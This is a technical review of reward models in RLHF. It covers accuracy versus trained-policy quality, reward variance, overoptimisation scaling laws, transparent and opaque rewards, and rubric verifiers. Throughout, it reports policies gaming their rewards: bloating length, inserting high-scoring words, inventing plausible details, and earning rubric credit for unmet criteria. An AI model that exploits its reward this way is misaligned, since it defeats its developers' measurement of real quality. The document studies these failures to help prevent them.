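Pairwise accuracy is good at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several responses, but much worse at predicting how good a policy trained against that model will be. Viswanathan and colleagues' checklist reward, for example, scored lower than an opaque reward model on RewardBench, but the policy trained with it followed instructions better. Experiments with more reward models show a similar pattern, which theory partly explains.

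### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 responses per question from one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. It then used each of 113 reward models to pick the highest-scoring response to each question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks on the seven tests was 0.87.

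They also used 17 reward models to train the same language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 and PPO results below come from different sets of tests, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
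| Same lineage as the policy, similar prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same lineage, trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Same lineage, different prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Different lineage | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

Among the nine reward models in the first row, a higher benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The one that scored 49.8 produced a policy averaging 60.2, and the one that scored 68.7 produced a policy averaging 59.8. The three highest-scoring reward models gave the best results with best-of-16 sampling but hardly improved the policy under PPO. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares an ancestor with the policy but was trained differently afterward. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own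 model instead of using the released reward model.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They treated each reward model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies, then measured the share of the possible improvement in true reward that each proxy achieved. If optimizing for the true reward raises the true score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing for the proxy raises it to 2.5, the share is 75%. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

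The correlation also depended on which pairs were in the accuracy test. Accuracy best predicted the best-of-n result when the pairs compared a middling response with a poor one, and the PPO result when they compared a very good response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO changes the policy more. Once a policy writes mostly good responses, the reward model's ability to tell poor ones from middling ones matters less.

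Several later papers also found that general benchmarks predict training results poorly:

- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on prompts from the policy's own training set. The correlation with RewardBench 2 was even negative, as *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had found for top models on the original RewardBench.
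- *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between its own scores and PPO results, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks.
- *R-Align* (2026) trained the same policy against two reward models with comparable scores on three benchmarks. With one the policy kept improving, and with the other its test results collapsed while its reward kept rising.

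One exception is *RoboReward* (2026), a robotics paper that found a strong positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning in simulated tasks. It measured accuracy by the size of the reward model's errors, whereas pairwise accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

### A correct ranking with too little spread

The size of the differences between scores matters because reinforcement learning uses it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every response correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. Suppose a policy writes four responses to a prompt equally often and almost never writes a fifth, which is gibberish. Two reward models score them as follows:

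| Response | Share of the policy's output | Wide scores | Narrow scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | 25% | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| B | 25% | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| C | 25% | −0.3 | 0.49 |
| D | 25% | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| E (gibberish) | Almost 0% | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Both reward models have perfect pairwise accuracy, and best-of-n would pick A with either. But the narrow scores mainly separate gibberish from everything else, and the policy rarely produces gibberish.

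In the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number for each response, a training step raises A's number in proportion to A's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. This product is 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 with the wide scores. With the narrow scores, whose average is 0.5, it is 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, so the increase is 30 times smaller. Multiplying every narrow score by 30 would make the increases equal, but it would also weaken the penalty for drifting from the starting policy by the same factor. Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

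They measure the spread by the reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the mean score, counting each response as often as the policy writes it. The variance is 0.45 for the wide scores and 0.0005 for the narrow ones. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

variance^(−1/3).

A variance 900 times smaller therefore makes the minimum time nearly ten times as long. This minimum applies to both the true reward and the proxy.

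To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, and used Wang and colleagues' ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five proxy reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They also made a perfectly accurate reward with low variance by squeezing ArmoRM's scores together without changing their order. The table leaves out two of the mixtures.

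| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM with squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. One proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM directly for the first couple of passes through the data. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could fall.

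After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed reward, which the researchers included on purpose. They note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models.

High reward variance doesn't help if the reward model scores responses wrongly. In a second experiment, a public reward model with a RewardBench score of only 65.4 had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised the policies' proxy reward the most, but not their true reward. Which of the four reward models worked best differed from policy to policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's responses well may give another's nearly equal scores.

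Transparent rewards can also have too little variance. If a rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria and all of a policy's responses to a prompt meet the same three, every response gets the same score and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. A developer can check for this without human labels by scoring several of the policy's responses to each prompt.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to judge the relevance, factuality or completeness of answers to ambiguous questions, and varied the number of training steps. Accuracy on factuality, for example, ranged from 64% to 77%. They then used these models to train small T5 language models. Differences in how much the rewards varied may explain part of the result. On relevance and completeness,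 the reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable rewards than the most accurate one, although on factuality it gave less variable ones.

The evidence for this paradox is limited to one dataset and one reward model design. Chen and colleagues also scored the policies with three other reward models, which were only 70–78% accurate. That is hardly better than the most accurate reward models they were testing, so a higher-scoring policy may not have given better answers.

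### Rare errors that optimisation magnifies

How much a loss of accuracy matters also depends on whether the errors are random. Wen and colleagues analyse a reward model whose score is the true reward plus independent random noise, with both following a normal distribution. In that case, best-of-n achieves on average the following share of the possible improvement:

share = sin(180° × (a − 0.5)),

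where a is pairwise accuracy measured against the true reward. An accuracy of 70% gives a share of 59%, 75% gives 71%, and 80% gives 81%. Losing five points of accuracy therefore costs 10 to 12 points of improvement, and drawing more responses still raises the expected true reward.

Suppose the reward model's errors all involve responses that cite an invented source. These make up 1% of the policy's responses, and the reward model scores them above all others. Only about 2% of random pairs contain such a response, so the flaw lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But if best-of-n draws 100 responses, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) that at least one cites an invented source, and best-of-n will then return one of them.

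Reinforcement learning can magnify the flaw further. Under the usual penalty of strength β for drifting from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If citing an invented source adds 7β to the reward, the odds of citing one rise about 1,100-fold, which takes invented sources from 1% of responses to about 92%.

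The opposite mistake would do much less harm. If the reward model gave very low scores to a random 1% of good responses, its accuracy would fall by a similar amount, but the policy could write other good responses.

Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy available. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), cited by Wen and colleagues, state in their paper's title that low training error does not guarantee low regret. The average error can be low even if the error on a rare response is very large. If a response makes up a share p of the data, an average error of ε allows an error as large as ε/p on that response. For example, if the average error is 0.01 and a response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the data, the error on it could be as large as 100. Ruling out such a large error would take an extremely low average error, and an even lower one for rarer responses.

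Training turns rare responses into common ones, so the reward model then scores a different mix of responses from the one in its test, a change called distribution shift. A larger test drawn from the original mix would measure the average error more precisely, but it would still give little weight to the responses that matter most after training.

### Equally accurate reward models that train different policies

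Reward models can agree on held-out data but disagree after distribution shift, even when they differ only in their random seeds. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. They did this for three tasks and three model sizes.

The 25 reward models for a given task and size had almost the same accuracy. For the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on assistant conversations (0.6 points). But when two of these reward models picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same summary only 40% of the time if they came from different T5 models, and 57% if they came from the same T5 model. For conversations, the figures were 44% and 55%.

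Different choices might be equally good, but the reward models also disagreed about how good the chosen summaries were. With best-of-64, the average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88 according to the reward model that chose the summaries, but only to 2.35 according to reward models built from other T5 models. About a quarter of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the model that chose. In reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting was weak.

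Averaging several reward models removes some of these individual errors. Scored by a larger reward model, best-of-64 summaries beat the starting policy's 90.0% of the time when chosen by an average of five reward models built on different T5 models, compared with 85.3% when chosen by a single reward model. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the reward models share. When policies were trained on assistant conversations, lists rose to about 50% of responses for three of the five reward models and for their average. Lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the preference data, so held-out pairs of that kind could hardly have revealed the problem. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that as more reward models are averaged, their independent errors cancel out, but the policy converges to one that suits their shared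 bias.

The problem in *Helping or Herding?* also occurs in other kinds of model. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently on other data. Underspecification is a consequence of the Rashomon effect. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

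Readable models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues use the example of a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate b and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate b − 1/D, which is 0.2 per day if b is 0.3 and D is 10, or if b is 0.7 and D is 2. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts under 5%. Because the parameters have a clear meaning, epidemiologists can measure the infectious period in patients and rule out one version. Someone who can read a reward's weights can use outside knowledge in the same way, for example to reject a version that rewards lists.

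In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) argues that averaging models does not solve the underlying problem, because an average of contradictory models is rarely the right one. He recommends specifying more precisely what a model must do and testing for it directly.

### When a gap in accuracy matters

A small accuracy gap between a transparent and an opaque reward model could therefore be trivial or serious. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for example, switching to sparse feature strengths lowered accuracy on safety from 94.7% to 92.4%. If all the errors are random and the labels are correct, the best-of-n formula gives 98.6% of the possible improvement before the switch and 97.2% after it. If the extra errors all come from overrating one rare kind of response, the same drop in accuracy could be enough for that kind to dominate the policy's output.

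Some transparent rewards are prone to systematic errors because of what they leave out. A formula with no term for factual accuracy will score a false answer above a true one whenever the false answer is longer or more polite, and a policy can learn to exploit this error. An opaque reward model could in principle learn to penalise the false answer, but the spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment shows that opaque models make systematic errors too.

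Developers can check whether an accuracy gap matters by briefly training a policy against each reward model, collecting the responses, and asking people to judge the pairs on which the two reward models disagree. The gap should matter little if the transparent model's extra mistakes are scattered and mostly involve responses of similar quality. But even a gap of one or two points is a reason to change the reward if the mistakes repeatedly favour the same feature and that feature becomes more common as training continues.

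## What optimisation does to opaque and transparent learned rewards

Training against an opaque reward model usually improves a policy at first and can later make it worse. In the most direct comparison so far, a transparent reward with 14 weights tracked a trusted score more closely than an opaque reward did as optimisation increased. That comparison used small models and best-of-n sampling, so it does not show which reward would track the score better under full reinforcement learning. Short, readable rewards can also fail quickly if they leave out something important.

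### How the trusted score rises and falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this pattern in 2022, using GPT-3 models that are small by today's standards. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used the six-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs.

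They measured the amount of optimisation against each proxy by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, which is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each experiment. The gold score starts at zero, a sets how fast it rises, and b sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh the improvement.

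With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the slope of the best-of-n curve, a − 2bd, reaches zero at d = a/2b = 2.5. The gold score peaks there at a²/4b = 1.25, which takes about 1,400 responses to reach. Doubling b halves both the distance to the peak and its height, and reaching the peak then takes only about 12 responses.

| Responses drawn | d | Gold score if b = 0.2 | Gold score if b = 0.4 |
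|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and bends more gradually, because log d grows more slowly than d. Distances are not comparable between the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same gain in proxy score.

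Larger proxies had a smaller b, and proxies trained on more data also did better. In reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not raise the gold score at any given distance from it. The penalty acted like early stopping, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that the effect of an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

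Random errors in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then a response with proxy score s has an expected gold score of

s × (variance of gold score) / (variance of gold score + variance of noise).

If the noise variance is one-third that of the gold score, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1.5. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. The researchers therefore attribute most of the fall to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

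One of their examples is the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 responses, a small proxy picked "A sponge". From 100, it picked a description of a tornado. The proxy's score for its pick rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

More data delays the peak, but with diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could achieve grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises it by only about 22%. The pattern persisted when noise changed a third of the labels. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing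 responses, but did not train a policy.

A developer can also collect new preferences on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that each round reduced overoptimisation, but that the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

### A transparent reward with 14 weights

Go and colleagues applied a gold-model test to a transparent reward. A language model rated each response from 1 to 10 on 13 attributes, using a separate question for each. They rescaled these ratings and the response's length to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the training data, then fitted 14 weights, one for each attribute and one for length. They tried both GPT-3.5 and the three-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL as the scorer. The opaque reward was Flan-T5-XL with a linear head, fine-tuned on the same preferences.

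They first tested how much each type of reward depended on the particular pairs it was trained on. They fitted two rewards of the same type to separate samples of 10,000 pairs, used one to pick the best of up to 256 responses, and scored that response with the other. The gap between the two scores widened clearly with the number of responses for the opaque design, but stayed much smaller for the transparent one. Transparent rewards became consistent with each other after about 500 training pairs.

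In the gold-model test, an opaque model trained on more data supplied the labels. The researchers calculated the rank correlation between the average proxy score and the average gold score as n increased. A correlation of 1 means the gold score rose whenever the proxy score did.

| Proxy reward | HH-RLHF (assistant conversations) | SHP (online forums) |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque, Flan-T5-XL | 0.665 | 0.057 |
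| 14 weights, Flan-T5-XL ratings | 0.926 | 0.928 |
| 14 weights, GPT-3.5 ratings | 0.997 | 0.981 |

On SHP, the opaque proxy's scores were almost unrelated to the gold scores. The test was easier for the GPT-3.5 version, because the researchers sampled at most 16 responses with it.

The researchers used the original human preferences instead of gold-model labels for their best-of-16 test, which Claude 2 judged. The table gives win rates on HH-RLHF for a wider set of rewards, each used to choose among responses from a smaller Flan-T5 model.

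| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Opaque, Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL's helpfulness rating alone | 70.7% |
| 14 weights, Flan-T5-XL ratings | 74.2% |
| 14 weights, GPT-3.5 ratings (one run) | 81.0% |
| Opaque, trained on more data | 82.9% |

The first three figures have standard errors of about three points. On SHP, the opaque and transparent rewards built on Flan-T5-XL nearly tied.

The helpfulness rating alone keeps most of the transparent reward's lead on HH-RLHF. It won 11.9 points more than the opaque reward and 3.5 points less than all 14 terms together, so we can't be sure that the other 13 added anything. The rating is a language model's overall judgement, which is as opaque as any other reward. The lead may therefore come mainly from what Flan-T5-XL had already learned about good answers. Go and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned opaque model may not have had enough preference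 data, and the opaque model's success with more data supports this. The result favours a transparent reward when data are scarce, but a developer with a large preference dataset might see no advantage.

### Why few weights resist exploitation

Fine-tuning can change billions of parameters in an opaque reward model, so the model can learn accidental patterns in the training pairs. If the preferred answers in one sample happen to contain a certain phrase, the model may reward that phrase everywhere. This may hardly affect accuracy on ordinary responses, but optimisation can magnify it like any other rare error.

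A formula with 14 weights can learn far fewer accidental patterns from its training data. If the attributes varied independently, fitting the weights to 10,000 pairs would typically leave an error of about 0.02 in each weight, compared with a weight of 0.246 for helpfulness in the GPT-3.5 version. An odd phrase can raise the reward only by raising one of the 14 scores, and the rated attributes are capped at 10.

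Fitting few weights does not correct errors in the attribute scores. Both rewards in the split-sample test use attribute scores from the same language model, so if that model overrates confident answers, both rewards will overrate them and still agree. The test therefore measures errors from fitting the weights but cannot detect errors in those scores.

Go and colleagues' examples include such an error. One response about the Mona Lisa named a "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" as the painter and dated the work to the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated this response above average for factuality and gave it the same score for detail as a correct answer. The correct answer still scored higher overall because it was rated higher on factuality and helpfulness. But a policy that learned to invent plausible details could raise its reward without becoming more accurate.

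Length is the only term without an upper limit. In the GPT-3.5 version its weight is 0.101, so a response ten standard deviations longer than average gains 1.01. Raising the helpfulness score from −0.89 (a bad answer in the paper's examples) to 1.91 (a very good one) adds only 0.69. A separate term counts against excessive length, but its weight is only 0.016. Small samples from Flan-T5 were unlikely to contain responses this long, but a policy trained with reinforcement learning could learn to write them.

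The weights also depend on the scorer. Readability has a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5-XL's. Several attributes overlap, so a negative weight does not necessarily mean that people dislike readable answers. But a policy trained on the Flan-T5-XL version could gain reward by writing less readable answers without lowering its other scores.

A transparent reward can also fail through omission. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a poor answer can earn full marks when a rubric criterion is missing or vague.

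### A readable formula under reinforcement learning

Kim and Seo trained policies with PPO on their hand-computed reward, built from length, repetition and relevance. They used Starling-34B, an opaque reward model, as the gold model and checked its scores every 500 training steps on 805 prompts.

A policy rewarded for length alone exploited that reward, even though it was clear exactly what the reward measured. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the length reward kept rising. The policy's average response grew from 126 to 351 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the share of its sentences that were relevant fell from 85.9% to 76.5%.

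Each added term made the reward safer to optimise. The table shows how closely the gold score followed each reward during training on Anthropic's data. It also gives each reward's accuracy on RewardBench and its policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4.

| Reward | RewardBench | Rank correlation with gold | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 52.2% | −0.66 | 16.9% |
| Length × non-repetition | 51.2% | 0.05 | 20.3% |
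| Length × non-repetition × relevance | 45.4% | 0.86 | 23.2% |
| Full reward, with a rule for each question type | 59.5% | 0.99 | 23.4% |
| UltraRM-13B (opaque) | 70.6% | – | 28.0% |
| Starling-34B (opaque, also the gold model) | 85.1% | – | 29.1% |

Adding relevance lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 51.2% to 45.4%, which is worse than guessing. But it raised the correlation with the gold score from 0.05 to 0.86, because it stopped the policy from gaining reward by drifting off topic. RewardBench contains few of the rambling answers that a policy writes when it drifts, so penalising them does little to raise accuracy.

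The full reward was 11 points less accurate than UltraRM, but policies trained on it were competitive. On Anthropic's data, its policy did better than UltraRM's on two benchmarks and worse on AlpacaEval. On a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, its policy had a 37.2% win rate on AlpacaEval, compared with 34.1% for UltraRM's. Training on the full reward also left the score on a collection of other language tasks at its starting value of 34.9, while training on UltraRM lowered it to 28.8 and training on Starling lowered it to 17.3.

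These results do not show what a developer would lose by making a learned reward transparent. Kim and Seo designed the formula by hand, trying features until the gold score rose with the formula's score. The formula also uses reference answers, which the opaque models did not have. Its success is limited to general helpfulness, since Kim and Seo did not try to cover safety or reasoning. When they doubled the training to 10,000 steps with other starting models, the gold score stopped rising after about 5,000 steps and often fluctuated.

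### Length as a hidden part of opaque rewards

An opaque reward model can learn to reward length without anyone intending it. *ODIN* (2024) trained an ordinary reward model on human preferences between assistant responses. People had preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The model was right on 86.8% of those pairs, but on only 39.3% of the pairs where people had preferred the shorter response. Its overall accuracy was 70.1%, about four points better than always picking the longer response.

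The researchers tried to control length during reinforcement learning. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting policy kept responses short but made them worse. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each token helped more, but it can only remove a linear relationship between length and reward.

ODIN instead separates length from quality while training the reward model. It gives the network two linear heads and fits the sum of their scores to human preferences. Extra penalties push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. They also push the two heads to use different directions in the network's activity. After training, the developer discards the length head and optimises only the quality score.

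| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Longer response preferred | Shorter response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN, quality head only | 69.2% | 82.4% | 45.4% |

This lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and almost eliminated the correlation with length. The researchers then trained policies with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax. When responses averaged at least 210 tokens, GPT-4 scored policies trained with ODIN higher than those trained with the ordinary reward at the same length. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's responses when comparing policies of similar length.

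ODIN makes one part of the reward visible and removable, much as ArmoRM does with its verbosity correction, but its quality score remains opaque, and policies can exploit other features in it. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes policies that filled incoherent text with high-scoring words, or wrote about a prompt's topic without answering the question. One wrote at length about Caribbean travel but never compared prices with Las Vegas as requested. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies.

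Correcting for length may not prevent overoptimisation, even where length is a known problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and similar methods. The reinforcement learning curve also fitted the results for these methods. A length correction did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

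Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that fitted a transparent and an opaque reward to the same preferences and then trained policies against both with full reinforcement learning. Viswanathan and colleagues trained policies using ArmoRM and an opaque Skywork model, but they used direct preference optimisation, and the two reward models were trained on different data.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) came closest, in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained two-billion-parameter policies with PPO on prompts from a different source than the reward models' training data, and scored the results with a seven-billion-parameter gold model. They compared ordinary opaque rewards with one that averaged an opaque score and a set of attribute scores from a separate model. The gold score rose steadily during training with the averaged reward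 but fell with ODIN, which suggests that ODIN's removal of length from the reward was not enough on unfamiliar prompts.

The averaged reward did worse than the opaque reward alone in best-of-n sampling. Zhang and colleagues blame the attribute model, which had much less training data. They therefore trained a single network with both an opaque head and an attribute head, which gave the best results under both methods. The policy did about as well with the opaque head alone as with the average of the two. Learning to predict attributes had apparently improved the shared network, so the developer got the benefit without using a readable score. None of these rewards used attribute scores alone, so the comparison doesn't show how a transparent reward would have done.

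Two other designs leave the same question open. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) builds the reward as a weighted sum of a few active factors, with no negative factors or weights, so one term can't cancel another. It reports much less overoptimisation than strong baselines, but the model learns its factors from data and nobody chooses in advance what they mean. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses named concepts and chooses which ones to label so the model needs fewer labels. Its main results cover preference accuracy and labelling effort, and don't show how the reward would behave once a policy began to exploit it.

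## What optimisation does to rewards written as criteria

Training a policy on a rubric, like training it on an opaque reward, can raise its score while making its responses worse. In the most detailed study so far, judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges who did not see the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. A policy can earn undeserved reward when the verifier credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet, or when the rubric leaves out something people value. Better verifiers help only with the first problem.

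### Why an omission can be costly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses rewards that include only some of the attributes people value. In its model, the attributes compete for a limited resource, so raising one eventually means lowering another. In one example, the designers of a website that recommends content value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and the example represents limited space and user attention by capping the sum of their squares at 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

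Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete reward works well at first, because revenue and engagement start low and are easy to raise. After the best point, every further gain in reward lowers the true value. The last step raises the reward by 0.14 and lowers the true value by 1.86.

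Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Gains in other attributes may still outweigh this loss. A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually takes the true value below any chosen level. First, pushing any attribute far enough, up or down, must make the state impossible or undesirable (formally, the achievable states above any given level of value must form a closed and bounded set). Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns, so that further increases add less value for the resources they use.

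A chatbot's response also uses a limited resource, the reader's attention. If a rubric rewards every extra fact and never rewards brevity, a policy can gain reward by writing answers that are too long to be useful. Leaving a quality out of the rubric should do less harm if it doesn't compete with the listed ones. The theorems also assume that optimisation reaches the highest possible reward, which real training rarely does. They apply equally to an opaque reward that omits something people value.

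The model suggests two remedies. The designer can prevent the system from changing the omitted attributes, or keep revising the reward to cover whatever matters most at the time. In the example, the designer would need to revise the reward or stop at 5, when all four attributes matter equally.

### When the verifier gives credit wrongly

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured verifier failure and rubric incompleteness separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met.

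Training used either a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same criteria but played no part in training. On the original model's responses, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak one agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and when it was wrong, it had usually credited a criterion that the response didn't meet. In science, it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%.

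To find out whether training exploits these mistakes, the researchers looked only at what the policy had recently gained. Every 25 training steps, they listed the criteria that the verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits.

If the policy gains credit for criteria with a total weight of 10, and the whole panel rejects the credit for criteria with a total weight of 4, the rate is 40%. The researchers consider the rate a conservative estimate because a credit counts as genuine if even one panel member accepts it.

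| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

With 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the medical rate under the weak verifier also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, so the problem wasn't limited to a small policy.

A rising rate doesn't prove that the policy is finding more loopholes, because as genuine improvements run out, wrong marks make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But other results show that the medical policy did eventually get worse. The panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score kept rising. The policy's HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%. With the strong verifier, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% at step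 350 and then held nearly steady.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds:

- Partial satisfaction (36.0%). The criterion requires several things and the response has only some of them. For example, it gives the right dose but not the period over which to give it.
- Implicit content (34.6%). The response never makes the required statement, but the verifier infers it from the context.
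- Imprecise matching (29.4%). The response mentions a related idea, or only the general topic, and the verifier accepts it as the specific claim required.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was almost the same for both and hardly changed during training. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones might prevent some errors of the first kind.

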